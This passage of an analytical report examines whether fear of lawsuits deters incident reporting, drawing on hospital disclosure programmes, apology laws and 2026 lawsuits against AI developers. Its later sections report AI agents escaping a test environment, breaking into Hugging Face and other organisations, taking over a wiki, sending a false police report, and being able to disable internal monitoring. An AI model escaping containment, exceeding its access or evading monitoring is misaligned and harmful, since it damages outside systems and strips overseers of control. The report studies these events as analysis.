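Norway's 9% is lower than the 14% in American hospitals and far below 57%. The Norwegian and American figures measure different things, since the American study covered mainly older patients and every kind of harm. Heavy bleeding after a birth can happen without any mistake, and Norwegian law leaves hospitals some discretion over what to report. But in an earlier analysis of the same births, Johansen and colleagues found failures of diagnosis or treatment in 56% of the events, or roughly 290. Even if those were the only events worth reporting, and all 49 reports concerned them, the units would have reported about 17% of them.

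The medium-sized units reported almost three times as large a share of their events as the large ones, under the same law and compensation scheme. For very serious events, the shares were 35% and 11%. There were only four medium-sized units and two large ones, so a single energetic manager could account for much of the difference. That possibility is also a reason to doubt that liability law is the main influence on reporting, since Norwegian hospitals differed more from each other than Norway appeared to differ from the United States.

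According to the records, staff told only seven of the 524 patients about a failure in their care, and only five about the possibility of compensation. A Norwegian doctor who tells a mother that her care went wrong faces much less legal risk than an American doctor would, and the mother may get money she would not otherwise have applied for. Doctors may have had conversations that nobody wrote down, and some may not have recognised the failures that the auditors found later. Even so, embarrassment or neglect seems a more plausible explanation for so few disclosures than fear of a suit.

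Evidence from the other no-fault countries is thinner. *Patient safety in primary care* reports that Öhrn and colleagues examined 113 Swedish malpractice claims involving death or serious injury and found that hospitals had reported only 20% of these cases to the national health board. Patients had noticed these injuries and thought them worth a claim, so one would expect an unusually high reporting rate. In New Zealand, where a public scheme has replaced most lawsuits over injuries, a study cited by Johansen and colleagues found significant underreporting of events in which a mother or baby died or was injured.

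### What no-fault systems leave in place

These countries removed most of the lawsuits and still have very large reporting gaps, so lawsuits are not necessary for a large gap. They could still contribute to the gap in America, because Norwegian staff may have had other reasons for silence that are weaker in American hospitals, such as less training in what to report.

No-fault compensation also leaves other sanctions in place, so a midwife can still lose her job, her licence or the respect of her colleagues. In Norway, hospitals must notify the supervisory board directly of deaths and very serious injuries, and only eight of the events in the study reached it under that rule. Staff may also have doubted that the other reports were safe, just as American pilots distrusted the first offer of immunity from the agency that could ground them.

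Norway's rules resemble Denmark's aviation law, which was followed by a sharp rise in reports. The two countries' results are compatible because the Danish figures count reports, while the Norwegian figures measure the share of events that were reported. Reports can rise by 75% while most events still go unreported. The Norwegian study has no count from before the 2012 reform, so reporting may have improved from an even lower level.

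Culture is harder to control for. Gallagher's survey found broadly similar attitudes to disclosure in Canada and the United States, but the two countries train doctors in much the same way. Norway differs from the United States in how it pays for hospitals, how it employs doctors and what it tells them to report, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the law.

Researchers could avoid some of the problems with comparing overall reporting rates by comparing patterns within each country. They would take the same kinds of birth injury in Norwegian and American hospitals and have reviewers judge which ones involved a failure of care. Norwegian staff might report fewer injuries of every kind for reasons unrelated to law. But if fear of lawsuits deters American staff, they should be less willing to report injuries that involved a failure than those that did not, and this difference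 should be smaller in Norway. Fear of discipline could produce the same pattern, so the comparison would work best between hospitals that treat staff similarly after a mistake.

### Silence before malpractice suits were common

Strong and weak liability can also be compared across time. If lawsuits had made doctors silent about their mistakes, doctors should have been open about them before malpractice suits were common. David Hyman and Charles Silver, two American law professors, argue that, contrary to the usual account, doctors were concealing errors long before then.

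The argument works well against the claim that ending lawsuits would restore a lost openness, but less well against the claim that lawsuits now keep doctors silent. A doctor in the 1920s may have said nothing because admitting a mistake would have driven patients away, while a later doctor may say nothing because her hospital's lawyer told her not to. Schwartz's interviews give some support to the second claim. Hospital risk managers in the 1970s were telling staff not to talk, which may have turned an old habit into a policy.

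Suits may also have been rare partly because doctors succeeded in concealing errors. A patient who never learns of an error cannot sue over it, and a doctor who knows this has a motive to keep quiet even if he has never met a colleague who was sued. Hospitals in that period also had few formal reporting systems, so the history is mostly about what doctors told patients and each other. It is less informative about written reports, which carry a different kind of risk because a lawyer can later demand them.

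Hyman and Silver also suggest testing how much doctors fear lawsuits by offering immunity from malpractice suits to those who follow evidence-based standards that the profession has developed. "If physicians fear malpractice as much as they say they do," they write in a passage quoted by the University of Illinois News Bureau, the offer should lead them to adopt such standards at once.

In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court interpreted the state's 2004 amendment on patients' access to records broadly and struck down some of the old protections for peer review. Hospitals could instead seek federal confidentiality by sending their reviews to a Patient Safety Organization, so Florida's hospitals had more reason than most to sign up with one. The state's hospital associations wrote to executives about this option in 2009.

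Florida hospitals did not join the organizations in large numbers. Arnold (2013), in *Peer Review Is Threatened, but (P)So What*, looked mainly at registrations of the organizations and found that Florida made little more use of them than other states did. He concluded that the organizations themselves might be unattractive. Hospitals may also have been less worried about disclosure than they had said during the campaign over the amendment. Or they may have doubted that a new federal law would override a right in the state constitution, in which case joining would have added paperwork without protecting them. Registrations are also a crude measure, because one organization can serve many hospitals and need not be based in the same state. It would be more convincing to compare how many hospitals had joined by 2012 in Florida and in Georgia or Alabama.

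## Whether openness leads to more claims

Two thirds of the doctors in Gallagher's 2006 survey thought that telling a patient about a serious error makes a lawsuit less likely, but defence lawyers have traditionally advised doctors to say nothing. Claims records suggest that a hospital can be open without facing more claims, at least if it also investigates the injury and offers to pay when its care was substandard. Laws that only keep a doctor's apology out of court have a worse record. Nearly all of this evidence comes from hospitals dealing with one patient at a time, so it is a poor guide for a company whose product may have hurt thousands of people.

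### How a communication-and-resolution programme works

Under the traditional approach, a hospital waits for a claim and then passes it to a defence lawyer. In a communication-and-resolution programme, the hospital acts as soon as it learns of an injury, even if the patient has not complained. Staff tell the patient what they know, investigate, and then explain what they found. If substandard care caused the harm, the hospital apologises and offers compensation. If the care was reasonable, it explains why and offers no compensation.

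*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) traces these programmes to efforts in the late 1990s to make health care more open. Medicare's administrators now require American hospitals to state whether they have one, but Benjamin and Gallagher think few organisations run them reliably.

### Claims at the University of Michigan

Lawyers had been telling staff at the University of Michigan's hospitals to "shut up" after an error. In July 2001, the hospitals began admitting fault and offering compensation when an internal investigation found an error. When it found none, they explained their reasons and fought the claim if necessary. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. The table compares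 averages from before the programme began with averages from after it was fully running in February 2003. For the time to resolve a claim, the later average covers all claims made after July 2001.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | −23% |
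| Median time to resolve a claim, in years | 1.36 | 0.95 | −30% |
| Total liability cost per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |
| Payments to patients per $1,000 of revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 | −59% |
| Legal costs per $1,000 of revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 | −61% |

The fall in lawsuits is too large to be due to chance, though the fall in claims that did not become lawsuits could be. Even if all 35 of the later claims still open when the study ended had become lawsuits, the number of lawsuits a year would have fallen by 42%. The hospitals also counted claims they had started themselves by approaching a patient, so greater openness could easily have raised the total.

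It is less certain that the programme caused the fall. The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were declining across Michigan during the same years. A 1994 state law had also capped some damages and made patients give six months' notice before suing. But the hospitals' claim rate was flat from 1995 until the programme began, and then fell. Their actuaries had expected it to stay flat until 2008.

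Nearly nine tenths of the savings came from lower payments to patients, not lower legal bills. The hospitals paid about 53 claims a year before the programme and 32 afterwards. Safer care or fewer weak claims could explain the drop, but some patients may have accepted less than a court would have awarded. The lower costs should reassure a hospital that fears openness, but they don't show that injured patients were better off.

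Michigan staff filed 2,660 incident reports in the 2001 fiscal year and 15,650 in 2008, a nearly sixfold increase, while lawsuits fell. The programme may not have caused the increase, because reports had already risen from 360 in 1998. Many of the new reports probably described near misses or minor concerns, and peer-review privilege may have kept others from plaintiffs. Still, the figures contradict the assumption that more reports always lead to more lawsuits.

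Michigan's doctors also faced less personal risk than most. The university employed nearly all of them and usually settled claims in its own name, so their names rarely appeared in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Doctors at a hospital that cannot offer this protection may be less willing to admit mistakes.

### Massachusetts and later evaluations

The Massachusetts evaluation, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared hospitals that adopted a programme with similar ones that did not. It found that trends in new claims and defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals with a programme. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital's trends got worse. Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*, which counts five hospitals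 instead of four, reports that new claims fell at the community hospitals and at one of the two academic medical centres, but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals.

These results are more modest than Michigan's and probably a better guide to what another hospital should expect. However, malpractice claims are rare, so a study of four or five hospitals could miss a small increase.

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of the Massachusetts programme, followed individual injuries. Of 989 events, 91% did not qualify for compensation and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy contrasts this with a national median of about $225,000 for plaintiffs who won malpractice suits, but patients who sue and win have probably suffered worse injuries. According to ASHRM, an association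 of hospital risk managers, Massachusetts limits the liability of nonprofit hospitals to $100,000, although they can settle for more. Patients there may therefore have less reason to sue than patients elsewhere.

A trial of the approach at five New York hospitals was less successful. AHRQ reports that 20 of 125 cases (16%) led to a claim or lawsuit. In 11 of the 20, substandard care had caused the harm, but the hospital had offered compensation in only three. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* concludes that the hospitals handled injuries well when their care had been adequate but were less consistent about offering money when it had not. These patients may have sued because they learned of a mistake and got no offer. Testing that would require knowing how many patients sued after receiving an offer.

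Programmes can apparently also work where doctors are not hospital employees. At Erlanger, a Tennessee hospital system whose doctors buy their own insurance, claims fell by 66% and defence costs by 51% after a programme began in 2009, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*. In a 2016 study of another health system, Lambert and colleagues found more incident reports and fewer claims, as in Michigan. PSNet notes that the change lasted more than seven years.

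*Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* (Schultz and colleagues, 2024) found only five studies of such programmes, counting apology laws among them. Three of the four that examined claims found a reduction. But Schultz and colleagues called the evidence across their whole review "very weak," because it came from few studies or from designs prone to bias. A 2026 review also found fewer claims and lower legal costs, according to KevinMD (2026).

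Before-and-after studies are particularly unreliable when claims are falling everywhere. The share of American doctors sued in a year fell by about 30%, from 2.3% in 2016 to 1.6% in 2024, according to MPL Association's *Hospital Professional Liability Risks Expand and Escalate*. A hospital that started a programme in 2016 could therefore have seen a large drop in claims even if the programme did nothing.

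### Laws that protect apologies

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Most protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and that patients would then be less angry and less likely to sue.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *Sorry Is Never Enough*, tested this with eight years of records from a large malpractice insurer. The records covered about 9,000 doctors, 90% of those in one specialty, and some regularly performed surgery. For surgeons, the laws did not substantially change the number of claims or the size of payments. For the other doctors, the total number of claims did not change, but claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits, and payments more than doubled, according to Commins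 (2019), in *Apology Not Accepted*.

The researchers attribute this to what a patient can learn from an apology. A patient with a sponge left inside her after an operation can see that somebody made a mistake, but one whose illness gets worse may not know whether her doctor missed a symptom or she was unlucky. If the doctor apologises, she may guess that he was at fault. She can't use the apology in court, but she can hire a lawyer and look for evidence that she can use.

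Many patients injured by negligence never make a claim. A Harvard study found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 injuries caused by negligence, according to MDedge. Suppose each claim comes from a different negligent injury. Out of 100 patients injured by negligence, about 13 would make a claim and 87 would not. If openness persuaded half of the 13 to drop their claims but led as few as 7 of the other 87 to sue, the hospital would face more claims in total.

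The researchers' explanation fits the difference between surgeons and other doctors better than another possible explanation, that doctors misunderstood the laws. A doctor who thinks the law protects everything he says may admit fault in a state that protects only expressions of sympathy, and the patient can then use the admission in court. But surgeons could make the same mistake, and their risk did not rise.

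*Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) reports more favourable results. Ho and Liu used a national record of malpractice payments to compare states before and after they passed apology laws. The number of paid claims rose by about 15% at first, which they attributed to faster settlements rather than more claims. The most serious cases settled about 20% faster, for $58,000 to $73,000 less. Claims for insignificant injuries, which usually settle soonest, fell by 16% to 18%, and Ho and Liu took this as a sign that total claims would eventually decline.

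Each study partly fills a gap in the other. Ho and Liu had no data on claims that ended without a payment, which made up more than half of the claims in the insurer's records. But only about 4% of the doctors in those records, roughly 360 people, had a claim in eight years, and the striking results come from only some of them. Neither study measured whether doctors apologised more.

Apology laws may not have made doctors feel much safer, either. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order extra tests or keep patients in hospital longer to protect themselves. In *The Failure of “Sorry”*, McMichael (2019) examined 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks and found no sign that the laws reduced this caution. Patients stayed slightly longer after a state passed one.

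### Why programmes and apology laws had different results

A hospital with a disclosure programme tells the patient about the error, explains it and offers to pay. An apology law does not require anyone to investigate or pay, so a patient may learn that something went wrong and then need a lawyer to get an explanation or any money. If the researchers are right about what an apology reveals, the offer of payment could be what prevents that information from leading to a lawsuit. McMichael and his colleagues put more weight on training, writing that doctors in the disclosure programmes had probably benefited from learning when and how to apologise (quoted in Advisory Board, 2019). None of these studies separates the effect of training from that of payment.

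The hospitals also chose to start their programmes, whereas an apology law applies to every doctor in the state. Ho and Liu warn that a charismatic administrator often introduces such a programme and may make other changes at the same time. A reluctant hospital that adopts a programme to satisfy Medicare might tell patients about errors but be slow to offer money, as the New York hospitals were. To find out how much enthusiasm matters, researchers could have a group of hospitals start their programmes in random order.

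Openness can also protect a hospital from a jury's anger. Gallagher, who now advises hospitals on these programmes, told UW Medicine that many verdicts above $100 million come after the patient's lawyer convinces jurors that the hospital could not be bothered to explain or apologise. He has an interest in promoting the programmes, but his point is consistent with the law on punitive damages, which can make concealing a mistake cost a hospital more than the mistake itself.

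The fear of lawsuits therefore looks exaggerated for a hospital that is prepared to investigate and pay. It is more reasonable for a doctor who apologises alone, before any investigation and without an offer of compensation, particularly if the patient had not suspected an error.

### One patient or thousands of customers

A hospital's incident report usually concerns one patient. If the hospital compensates her, the report is unlikely to cause much more trouble, because it proves little about anyone else's care. But a manufacturer's report about a design flaw can help everyone the flaw has injured. If the company pays the first customer, the next customer's lawyer can still ask for the same report and use it to prove that the company knew about the flaw. An AI developer with millions of users would be more like the manufacturer than the hospital.

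In a hypothetical case, a product has injured 5,000 people. If the company stays quiet, 250 of them will make claims that cost an average of $200,000, or $50 million in total. If it tells every customer and settles quickly, the average cost falls by half, a larger saving per claim than most hospitals could expect. Openness would still cost the company more than silence if more than 500 people, or one in ten of those injured, made claims. The many lawsuits that followed Bayer's recall of Baycol show how quickly new claims can arrive.

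Like a company issuing a recall, a hospital that tells every patient about errors risks alerting people who would not otherwise have sued. But the hospital can start with a few cases and change its approach if claims increase, whereas a company cannot take back a recall notice. Each patient also has to prove negligence in her own treatment, while thousands of customers can rely on the same evidence of a defect.

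Some hospital incidents resemble product defects. If a hospital discovers that it has used badly cleaned instruments on hundreds of patients, a single report could help all of them. Claims data from such incidents would be more informative to a manufacturer than Michigan's averages.

The company's disadvantage from being open is greatest when it publicly announces a danger that customers had not noticed. It is smaller for an internal report, because customer complaints may already prove that the company knew. Staying silent also has legal risks, since delay adds victims and the risk of punitive damages, and this offsets part of the disadvantage.

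Companies outside health care also have less legal protection if they apologise. Of the 36 states with apology laws in January 2009, only six covered all industries, according to Ho and Liu, and the rest covered only health care.

Outside medicine, the hospital approach should work best for accidents with few victims who already know what hurt them. Cruise's driverless taxi had injured one pedestrian, and few other people would have learned from a full account of the crash that they might have a claim. But Cruise's other cars ran the same software, so anyone they injured later could have used that account as proof that Cruise had known about the problem.

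## AI developers' disclosures and the lawsuits around them

In July 2026, OpenAI publicly disclosed a serious incident that California's AI law did not require it to report. Four months later, California sued the company, partly over the incident and partly over details it had allegedly withheld. The state used OpenAI's own publications as evidence, so a cautious developer might decide to publish less. But OpenAI kept disclosing incidents after officials began demanding its records, and it would probably have been sued even if it had stayed silent, because the incident's victim already knew about it.

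### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it learned of the intrusion only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

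OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a longer report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. OpenAI said the July incident had not affected customer data, but Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI probably meant its own customers' data, but anyone who read only its assurance would not have learned that those datasets were accessed.

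OpenAI also commissioned an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators could describe what the agents did, but at OpenAI's request they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, praised their work but said it barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

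On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The posts came from an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

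Ruberry (2026) reports in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. These notices were disclosures to possible plaintiffs rather than incident reports. According to Mission Local, Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents of their own after the Hugging Face attack, disclosing that their models had also gained access to other organisations' live systems.

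### Why California received no report

SB 53, a California law signed in 2025, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold." Mission Local explains that the duty covers a limited set of events outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive model behaviour, physical injury or death. OpenAI's agents had been taking part in an evaluation, and the known damage was to computer systems.

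The absence of a report to the state is therefore not evidence that a developer feared lawsuits, because a developer without that fear would also have had nothing to file. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents also fell outside the law, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Because the reporting threshold is so high, a lack of reports could mean that nothing serious enough had happened or that companies were ignoring the law.

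Fear of lawsuits might still have influenced the rule itself, just as a hospital can protect itself by keeping its list of reportable events short. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July incident. But SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, so companies had reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to incident reporting.

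OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 too. Yet *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on 21 August, a month after announcing the attack, the company asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation. A company that mainly feared its own records being used against it would be unlikely to ask for a law that made it look for more incidents. But OpenAI had already suffered the bad publicity, and competitors may find it harder to afford the monitoring, as the executive Darren Kimura pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

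### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, an interference with rights the community shares. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

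According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third. OpenAI knew about all of them by the time it gave the state the total, so the undisclosed incidents, unlike many of the hospital events, cannot be explained by a failure to recognise them. But OpenAI may have discovered some of them only recently, or thought them too minor to publish. Neither figure shows how serious the incidents were.

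Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office "detailed information about the full universe of incidents known to the company." He says it answered his subpoenas with published material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, quotes the complaint's allegation that the company "failed to substantially comply" with a subpoena of 30 September. Bonta sued 47 days later. Companies often negotiate longer than that over broad document demands, so the delay alone would not prove concealment.

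OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour of its models since July. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI listed its technical report, the independent report, the notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. It said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general.

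OpenAI may have published as much as it says and still have given Bonta's office as little as he says. A company decides which incidents to describe in a published report and in how much detail, whereas a subpoena asks for what the investigator wants to know. The lawyers who handled computer break-ins in the interviews described earlier made a similar distinction, disclosing that an attack had happened but keeping the explanation out of writing.

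Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. That is a trivial sum for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March, according to The Next Web (2026). A different way of counting violations could produce a much higher total. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and an order that restricted testing could cost it far more than $400,000.

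### Where the state found its evidence

The table traces six of California's allegations to their probable sources, using the complaint and the accounts by Boone, Headwaters Wire and Mission Local.

| Allegation | Source of the information |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statements to the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI did not notice the attack until Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's own account |
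| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Probably the outside investigation, which gave the same figure |
| Agents working inside OpenAI could disable its monitoring | An OpenAI publication from October |
| Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | An OpenAI research report from November |
| OpenAI did not keep its promises of robust monitoring | OpenAI's public assurances, including its Preparedness Framework |

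Four of the six draw on material OpenAI published or commissioned about its incidents and research. That material clearly helped the state, particularly OpenAI's admission that it had not noticed the attack. Its acknowledgement that it had seen irregular activity in May could also help, because it bears on whether OpenAI had notice.

However, the most damaging number came from the state's investigation, and OpenAI could not have kept it from the state just by publishing less. The allegations of deception also depend heavily on the company's promises. Bonta notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. A lawyer trying to protect a developer from such claims would worry about its promises at least as much as its incident reports.

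Other officials used OpenAI's disclosures as a starting point. Two weeks after the first announcement, a coalition of state attorneys general asked for all material on any earlier incident in which an OpenAI model had entered a computer system without permission (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026) defined the July intrusion partly by citing OpenAI's blog post. But it also cited Hugging Face's timeline, so Alabama could have written much the same demand if OpenAI had published nothing.

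*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compared California's suit with those of other states. Most of the other suits allege that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's users by hiding the incidents, and some states want a court to order OpenAI to disclose incidents.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law, seeking court orders rather than damages. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rely mainly on press reports and the developers' own warnings about AI.

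The press reports concern incidents at several companies. In one, agents tried to hack a university's digital library. In others, they gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Some journalists may have learned of these events from company disclosures or from the notices OpenAI sent to victims, but a university or a police force could also have told them. The citations therefore don't show how much of the plaintiffs' information originally came from the developers.

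The nonprofits quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world." They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms. None of these is an incident report. Executives could have kept this material from the plaintiffs only if they had stopped talking about the dangers of AI altogether, years before the Hugging Face attack.

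The choice of defendants also weakens the idea that a developer can avoid lawsuits by keeping incidents quiet. Mission Local named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies that had publicised incidents, but the nonprofits also sued Google and SpaceX. California sued only OpenAI, though Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents too. If disclosure alone had prompted the state to sue, it would likely have sued them as well. OpenAI's incident was probably more serious, and other suits may follow.

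### Injuries from chatbots

Lawsuits over chatbots usually begin with a user's conversations, which the user or the family may already have. In April 2026, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that a former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), he sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She did not need an incident report from OpenAI to learn of the harm.

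Florida, which sued in June, also described conversations between ChatGPT and children, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. A written internal warning could be strong evidence for that claim, while a public incident report would add little to the evidence from the conversations themselves.

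Internal records matter even more when a plaintiff accuses a company of failing to warn. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for both negligent failure to warn and strict liability for failure to warn, which does not require proof of carelessness. Lines will still want to show that OpenAI knew or could have known about the danger. If an employee wrote a report about 50 users with similar delusions, each of those users could request it in discovery, as could anyone the chatbot harmed later. A developer, like a manufacturer, therefore has a much stronger reason to fear internal reports about chatbots than reports about a single break-in.

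A developer may also be sued for failing to report something. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The case concerns warning about a dangerous user, not reporting the company's own mistake, but a lawyer who advises a developer to keep quiet about what it sees in conversations now has to consider this risk.

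### Whether lawsuits made OpenAI less open

These events could be read as evidence that disclosure brought lawsuits and will lead developers to disclose less, or that legal pressure made OpenAI more open. Knowing which disclosures OpenAI could have avoided helps in choosing between these readings.

| OpenAI's disclosure in 2026 | Who outside the company already knew |
| --- | --- |
| 21 July: the Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face |
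| 26 August: a longer report on the intrusion | Hugging Face and the public |
| 5 September: the posts on the German wiki | Researchers who had published the day before |
| By early October: notices to more than 100 organisations | Perhaps some of the recipients |
| October: agents that could disable internal monitoring | Probably nobody |

The first three disclosures show little about OpenAI's willingness to expose itself to risk. Hugging Face could have announced the attack at any time, and OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode only after other people had described it. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason for its earlier silence about the wiki episode, but so are embarrassment and a belief that posts on an abandoned website did not matter.

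The last two disclosures are harder to explain if fear of lawsuits governed OpenAI's decisions. Many of the 100 organisations might never have noticed the activity, and by telling them OpenAI risked many claims, as a company does when it announces a recall. The October publication revealed a weakness that outsiders could hardly have found, and OpenAI released it after the states had demanded records of earlier incidents and California had served its subpoena. Bonta later cited the publication in his complaint, and he also cited research that OpenAI published in November.

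Legal pressure may have prompted these disclosures, since a company that expects investigators to obtain its records has a reason to publish the bad news first, in its own words. Some recipients may also have had a legal right to the notices. And OpenAI could have been fairly open but still held back for fear of lawsuits, publishing 27 incidents when it would otherwise have published, say, 60.

The order of events does not show what caused them. California sued after OpenAI's disclosures, but also after a large attack, several press investigations and a dispute over subpoenas, and any of these might have been enough to prompt the suit. Similarly, the disclosures that followed the states' letter might have been in preparation before it arrived.

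The figures in the complaint offer a starting point for a better test. If OpenAI had published 27 of about 80 known incidents by November 2026, researchers could later compare that share with the share for incidents that occurred after the suit. A fall would suggest that the suit had made the company more cautious about disclosure, while a rise would suggest that the accusation of concealment had pushed it to publish more. Researchers would need to compare incidents of similar severity. They would also need a reliable count of the incidents OpenAI knew about, which California says it can't get.

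Developers may hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the AI blogger thezvi describes a candid OpenAI report on an internal model that misbehaved so badly that the company took it offline. He writes that OpenAI did not share the report on its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype. Unlike a car maker's announcement of a faulty ignition switch, a report that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, so a company that publishes one may attract scepticism as well as lawsuits.

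### Lawyers and the limits on the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, and their 18-day window excluded the first irregular activity in May. These look like limits a defence lawyer would want. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show what the company should have done differently, and it helps to prove that the company knew or should have known of the problem. Lawyers who handled computer break-ins kept recommendations out of forensic reports for similar reasons.

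But the resemblance is not direct evidence that lawyers narrowed the report. Mission Local attributes the limits to OpenAI but doesn't report its reasons or who at the company asked for them. A narrow scope also lets investigators finish quickly, and these investigators published within about six weeks of the last day they examined. Security staff may have objected to outsiders describing safeguards that attackers could study. OpenAI also let the investigators publish findings that embarrassed it, whereas lawyers who handle break-ins often want no written report at all.

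The redactions in the messages that California received are just as ambiguous. OpenAI could have removed details to protect itself in court, or to protect the victims by withholding their names and the unrepaired weaknesses in their systems. Emails in which OpenAI negotiated the scope of the investigation with METR and Redwood Research would be more revealing. Because both groups were outsiders, a court might well order OpenAI to produce those emails, although messages between OpenAI and its own lawyers would probably remain privileged.

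### What employees risk

In August the coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect staff from retaliation if they reported unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The request shows that the officials considered retaliation a risk, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had punished anyone or that its employees had withheld reports for fear of retaliation.

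Many people in the AI industry have spoken openly, but their statements are weak evidence about whether fear deters people from reporting safety incidents. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, and an OpenAI employee announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* in October. The signers were hard to single out in so large a group, and the employee who resigned no longer had a job to lose. They also spoke about the general direction of AI, whereas an engineer who reports that a colleague's test went wrong is much easier to identify and has to keep working with that colleague.

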